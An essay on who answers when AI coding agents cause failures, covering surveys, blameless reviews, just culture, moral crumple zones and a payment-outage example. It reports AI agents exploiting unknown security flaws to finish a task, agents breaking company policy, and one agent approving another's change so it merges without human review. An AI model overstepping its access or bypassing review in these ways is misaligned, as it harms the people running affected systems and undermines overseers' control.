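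The company can fairly question the payments team about a change it never saw, because that team knew the database's limit and could have written a check that applied to everyone's changes. System owners can reasonably answer for the conditions under which changes enter their system, provided they have the power to set them.

Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, classify organisations by who has independent authority to accept the risk that remains in a change. Role charts, lists of code owners and the number of approvals don't show who has this authority, because somebody else may be able to overrule the people named. A safety team has it if nobody can normally waive the need for the team's consent.

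Wang and Liu's running example is an order system that marks an order "cancelled" both when a customer cancels it and when the time for payment runs out. Developers want a separate "expired" status for the second case. Agents can quickly make that edit across many programs, but people must decide what happens if a payment arrives after an order expires. If the order team and the payment team each have independent authority, both must accept the change. Wang and Liu haven't yet tested their theory, but it does expose a weakness in the ten-agent example, where an engineer from another team could approve a change to the payments team's own service. The payments team can be held responsible for the missing check, but not for consenting to the change, because nobody asked it to.

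The team that runs the agent tools has the opposite difficulty. It controls the defaults for every operator but can't know the limits of every database. If it had to answer for every failure, it might restrict the agents so tightly that employees turned to tools the company hadn't approved. Such tools are already common. In WitnessAI's *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026), 47 per cent of respondents named IT and infrastructure as the department where unsanctioned AI use occurred most, more than named any other. The survey doesn't show that strict rules caused this use. The tool team needed only to see that operators shouldn't approve their own agents' changes to another team's service, which didn't require knowing about the 500 connections.

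Executives are the furthest from the change, and many feel they lack control. IBM (2026) and Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 technology executives and found that two-thirds of chief information officers and chief technology officers were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. Seventy per cent of all respondents said teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track.

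But executives control where agents may work, how many people check the work and how fast the company expands it. They can answer for those decisions even if they can't explain the number 40. The UK's senior managers regime applies much the same standard, since it requires reasonable steps rather than perfect results. The executive who should answer for them may also be more senior than the CIO, as 80 per cent of IBM's respondents said their chief executive was driving the AI programme.

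These five rules conflict only if the company insists on finding one culprit, since each person can answer for the decision they made. But five people may give partial explanations that nobody puts together, so one person also needs to assemble the full account and make sure the fixes happen. For an outage, the head of the team that owns the system is usually a good choice, because that person is already responsible for keeping it running. Giving them this job shouldn't imply that they caused the failure.

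### Whom companies expect to answer

Surveys suggest that companies haven't settled on how to divide responsibility. Each survey in the table has a sponsor that sells products related to the problem.

Baron's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey sponsored by Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) dates the survey to January 2026 and gives its sample as 228 people. WitnessAI, which sells AI security software, commissioned the Harris Poll to survey US executives. 8x8, a communications company, hired Censuswide for *CIOs Carry the Blame for AI Failure* (2026). CloudBees, which sells software delivery tools, describes its sample in *81% of Enterprise Technology Leaders Report Production Failures from AI-Generated Code* (2026). Aikido, a security vendor, asked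 about vulnerabilities for its *State of AI in Security & Development* (2026), and ITPro's *AI-generated code is now the cause of one in five breaches* includes some of the resulting percentages.

| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron | 228 IT and security professionals | Who decides how agents log in and what they can access | Security 28%; engineering 21%; IT 19%; identity team 9%; no clear owner 9% |
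| WitnessAI | 300 senior US executives | Who has primary responsibility for AI risk | CIO 30%; chief information security officer 15%; shared 14% |
| 8x8 | 2,501 CIOs and CTOs in five countries | Who is accountable when an AI agent makes an error | CIO 52%; customer service leaders 16%; legal or compliance 6% |
| CloudBees | Over 200 enterprise technology leaders | Who is responsible when AI-generated code breaks production | CTO or vice president of engineering 46%; developer who shipped it 7% |
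| Aikido | 450 security leaders, developers and security engineers | Who would be accountable if AI code caused a security incident; several answers allowed | Security team 53%; developer 45%; whoever merged it 42% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the questions, because managing an agent's access is a different job from explaining an outage. Respondents' jobs matter too, since 8x8 surveyed only CIOs and CTOs, while Aikido included developers. Only Aikido clearly let respondents name several parties, as its three most common answers add up to 140 per cent. In Baron's sample, security's lead over engineering is small enough to be due to chance.

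WitnessAI also found that 20 per cent of vice presidents called responsibility for AI risk shared, compared with 4 per cent of the most senior executives. The two groups may have worked for different companies, so the gap doesn't prove that executives misunderstand their own staff. But it does suggest that executives should ask the people running the agents whom they would call after a failure.

The person held accountable for a failure may also lack evidence of what the agent did. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (The News International, 2026) reports on a Harris Poll survey of 685 CIOs in eight countries, commissioned by the AI software company Dataiku. In the UK, 53 per cent of CIOs had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers, compared with 31 per cent across all eight countries. Only 49 per cent of the UK group could provide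 an audit trail of what an agent had done. In Baron's survey, 69 per cent agreed that they could trace an agent's action to its context or initiator, but only 25 per cent agreed strongly.

These figures describe whom people expect to answer. They don't show whom companies actually questioned after a failure, or what happened to that person.

### Blameless reviews and just culture

Many software companies begin with a blameless postmortem. Allspaw (2012), then at the online marketplace Etsy, described the practice in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture*. Engineers who contributed to an incident give a detailed account of what they did, saw and assumed, and the company promises not to punish them for it. Otherwise, the engineers might leave out details the company needs to prevent a repeat.

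Agents strengthen the case for this promise, because the session log may exist only on the operator's computer, and an operator who expects a disciplinary warning has a reason to delete it.

In a blameless review of the payment outage, the reviewers would record that the engineer didn't check the limit, but also that the diff contained only one number, that the approval rule accepted the operator's click, and that nothing connected the payment service's settings to the database's limit. They would then ask why approving the change had seemed reasonable at the time. These findings lead directly to an automatic check and a better approval rule, while blaming the engineer leads mainly to advice to be more careful.

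A review that rules out every consequence does not meet Bovens's definition of accountability. "Just culture", an idea from aviation and other dangerous industries, keeps some consequences. *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (Reason, 1997) describes a workplace where people trust the organisation enough to report mistakes but know which conduct it won't accept. EU aviation law protects staff whose actions fit their experience and training, but not those responsible for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

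A version of just culture that David Marx popularised in health care separates three kinds of conduct. After an honest slip, a manager should support the employee and improve the system. If someone takes a risk they don't recognise, or believe is justified, the manager should coach them and remove whatever makes the shortcut attractive. Discipline is for people who knowingly disregard a serious and unjustifiable risk.

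An operator who names the wrong database in a task has probably made a slip. One who approves agents' changes unread because the whole team does so usually needs coaching. An operator could fairly face discipline for giving agents the production password to save ten minutes after reading a clear ban on doing so, or for editing a session log to hide what they asked for. The amount of damage shouldn't decide how the company classifies the behavior, because ten engineers who approve changes unread have all made the same choice, even if only one change causes an outage.

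Reason also suggests a substitution test: would another person with similar training have acted the same way in the same situation? If so, punishing this one is unlikely to help. When an agent is involved, the test should be whether another operator with the same tools, training and workload would have given the agent that task and that access. It is easy to test the agent's behavior instead. Hochstein rightly remarks that a colleague who used unknown security flaws to finish a task, as OpenAI's agents did, would seem unreasonable, but the operator didn't choose that method.

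Dekker argues in *Just Culture* that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where it falls. In the payment example, the tool team has an interest in finding that the engineer was careless, and the engineer's manager may have set the workload, so neither the team nor the manager should decide alone. The company should also keep any disciplinary inquiry separate from the postmortem and say beforehand which conduct the blameless promise doesn't cover.

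The published accounts of the incidents at Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic mention no employee being disciplined for a change an agent made. This is weak evidence of leniency, because employers rarely publish such decisions. Hochstein expects a serious incident in which agents try to repair a system, make it worse and leave people to take over, but says he has no idea how people will respond to the agents' part in it.

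### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person nearest to a failed automated system can take the blame and so protect the technology's reputation. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light in the control room suggested to the operators that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. Early accounts strongly emphasized operator error. An approval record can mislead similarly, because it doesn't show whether the person who clicked "approve" checked the change.

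Amazon's "user error" explanation might be an example, but outsiders can't tell without knowing what the engineer could see and control. The engineer in the payment example is a clearer candidate, because the change record lists the engineer but not the people who wrote the approval rule.

Survey results are mixed on whether companies blame the person closest to the failure. Only 7 per cent of CloudBees' respondents named the developer who shipped the code, and far more named an engineering executive. CloudBees interprets this as blame moving up to executives when nobody can show what they checked. But according to ITPro, half of the developers in Aikido's survey expected to take the blame if AI code they wrote introduced a vulnerability. Both could be right if executives answer to the board in public and developers take the consequences inside the company. An executive can also be a crumple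 zone, because a CIO who neither chose the agent nor had the power to limit it has little more control than the engineer.

The idea can excuse too much, however. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme on a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. US accident investigators treated the driver's distraction as the immediate cause, but also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers and its failure to guard against the inattention that automation encourages. The driver was the nearest human and had real control, since they could have watched the road, but that doesn't excuse Uber for relying on one bored person to do so.

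Elish's argument is therefore best used as a reason to apply the four tests before holding the first person named in the log responsible, but it doesn't prove by itself that this person is innocent.

### The responsibility gap

Whoever makes or operates a machine is normally responsible for it because they can predict and control what it does. Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, notes that a machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. If responsibility requires control and knowledge, Matthias argues, there may be no suitable person to blame. Society must then either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

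Matthias's gap differs from the responsibility vacuum, which arises when people approve changes faster than they can understand them. Even a perfectly predictable agent can create a vacuum if it produces enough changes, while the gap could occur when an operator has all day to watch a single agent.

One reply is that people can answer for the decision to use an unpredictable machine. A company doesn't need to predict an agent's next command to keep production passwords away from it. A check that rejects more than 500 connections works whether or not the agent had a good reason for choosing 40. Much of the control that matters comes from the systems around the agent, which people set up.

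Another reply relies on what Hart called role-responsibility, the duties that come with a position. His example is a ship's captain, who is responsible for the safety of the ship. A company can similarly decide in advance that the head of payments must explain every payment outage and make sure somebody repairs the damage. That person can accept the duty without foreseeing each failure.

Neither reply removes the gap entirely. Even if the company tested its agents, limited their access and gave reviewers enough time, an agent may still cause damage that no competent person would have predicted. It would be wrong to punish an employee for that. But the gap is only in blame, as it is when a well-maintained machine breaks. The company can still pay for the damage, and someone can still explain what happened and what will change. The payment outage was different, because doubling a limit without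 checking the database is an ordinary mistake.

### How people split blame in experiments

Psychologists have tested how people divide blame between humans and machines, though mostly outside software. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) described hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers, each either a person or a machine, shared control of the car. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

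The payment example resembles the case with two mistakes, because an agent chose a bad number and an engineer approved it. If managers think as the participants did, they may focus on the engineer's approval and give too little attention to the agent and the people who configured it. This would push blame towards the nearest human, as Elish fears.

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports a different result for bail decisions. Participants blamed AI and human decision-makers to a similar degree for the same task, but assigned more responsibility to humans in other senses, such as the duty to oversee future decisions. So people may be willing to blame an AI while still expecting a human to put things right.

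Both experiments used imagined cases and participants who had no stake in the outcome. A manager investigating a real outage knows the people involved, has to keep working with them and may share the fault. The experiments are a reason to watch for a bias towards blaming the operator, but they can't show how strong that bias is inside companies.

### The ten-agent example, one fact at a time

The table below makes small changes to the payment example to show where each way of dividing responsibility works. In the "hidden default" case, a setting the engineer didn't know about merges a change as soon as another agent approves it. In the "skipped review" case, the company requires the payments team's consent, but the engineer uses an emergency bypass to avoid waiting. In the "impossible workload" case, a manager has ordered the engineer to run ten agents and clear all 30 of their changes every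 day.

| Who answers | Original example | Hidden default | Skipped review | Impossible workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Engineer, for not asking the payments team | Engineer, unfairly | Engineer, for using the bypass | Engineer, mostly unfairly |
| Approver | The same engineer | No person approved | No person approved | The same engineer, without time to check |
| System owner | Payments team, for the missing check | Payments team, for the missing check | Payments team, for the missing check but not the bypass | Payments team, for the missing check |
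| Team that runs the agent tools | Tool team, for the approval rule | Tool team, for the default | Tool team, for an unwatched bypass | Tool team, for setting no limit on agents |
| Executive | Executive, for allowing agents on payment systems | Executive, if nobody had the job of reviewing defaults | Executive, if bypasses were routine | Manager who set the target, and any executive who approved it |

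In the original example, the tool team has the most to explain. It let operators approve their own agents' changes to any service, so any operator in the company could have made the same mistake. The engineer should explain why they didn't ask the payments team, since they knew they were changing another team's service, even if they didn't know the database's limit. The payments team should explain the missing check, unless nobody had told it that other teams' agents could edit its settings. The executive should explain what evidence supported the decision to allow agents on payment systems. Nobody deserves punishment on these facts. The engineer followed the company's rule, and another engineer in the same position would probably have approved the change too.

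Suppose the engineer notices the new number and leaves the pull request open to ask the payments team in the morning. Overnight, the second agent approves it and the hidden default merges it. Making operators answer for their agents' acts as for their own would put the blame on the wrong person, because the engineer did what a careful person should do. The tool team should answer for the default, even if a vendor introduced it in an update, because reviewing updates is part of running the tools. The vendor's terms won't change that. If the tool team had clearly announced the setting and the engineer had ignored the notice, the engineer would have more to answer for.

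The engineer is most accountable when they skip the review. They knew the payments team had to consent, there was no emergency, and they could have waited until the next day. A just culture allows discipline for a wilful violation like this, but discipline would be much harder to justify if engineers used the bypass every week and their managers knew. Such bypassing may be common. According to CloudBees, 93 per cent of respondents had a formal process for reviewing and releasing AI-generated code, but only 56 per cent said they always enforced it. If instead a colleague on the payments team had approved the change without opening it, that colleague would have to explain the approval, and the engineer could reasonably say they had asked the right people.

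Most of the responsibility falls on the manager who set the target, because it made the engineer's workload impossible. Proper reviews would take ten hours a day, which the manager could have worked out before giving the order. The engineer should still have warned the manager that there wasn't time to check every change. If the manager heard that warning and told the engineer to carry on, the manager should answer for the changes approved unread. If the engineer had started ten agents on their own initiative, the ten hours of review would count against the engineer instead.
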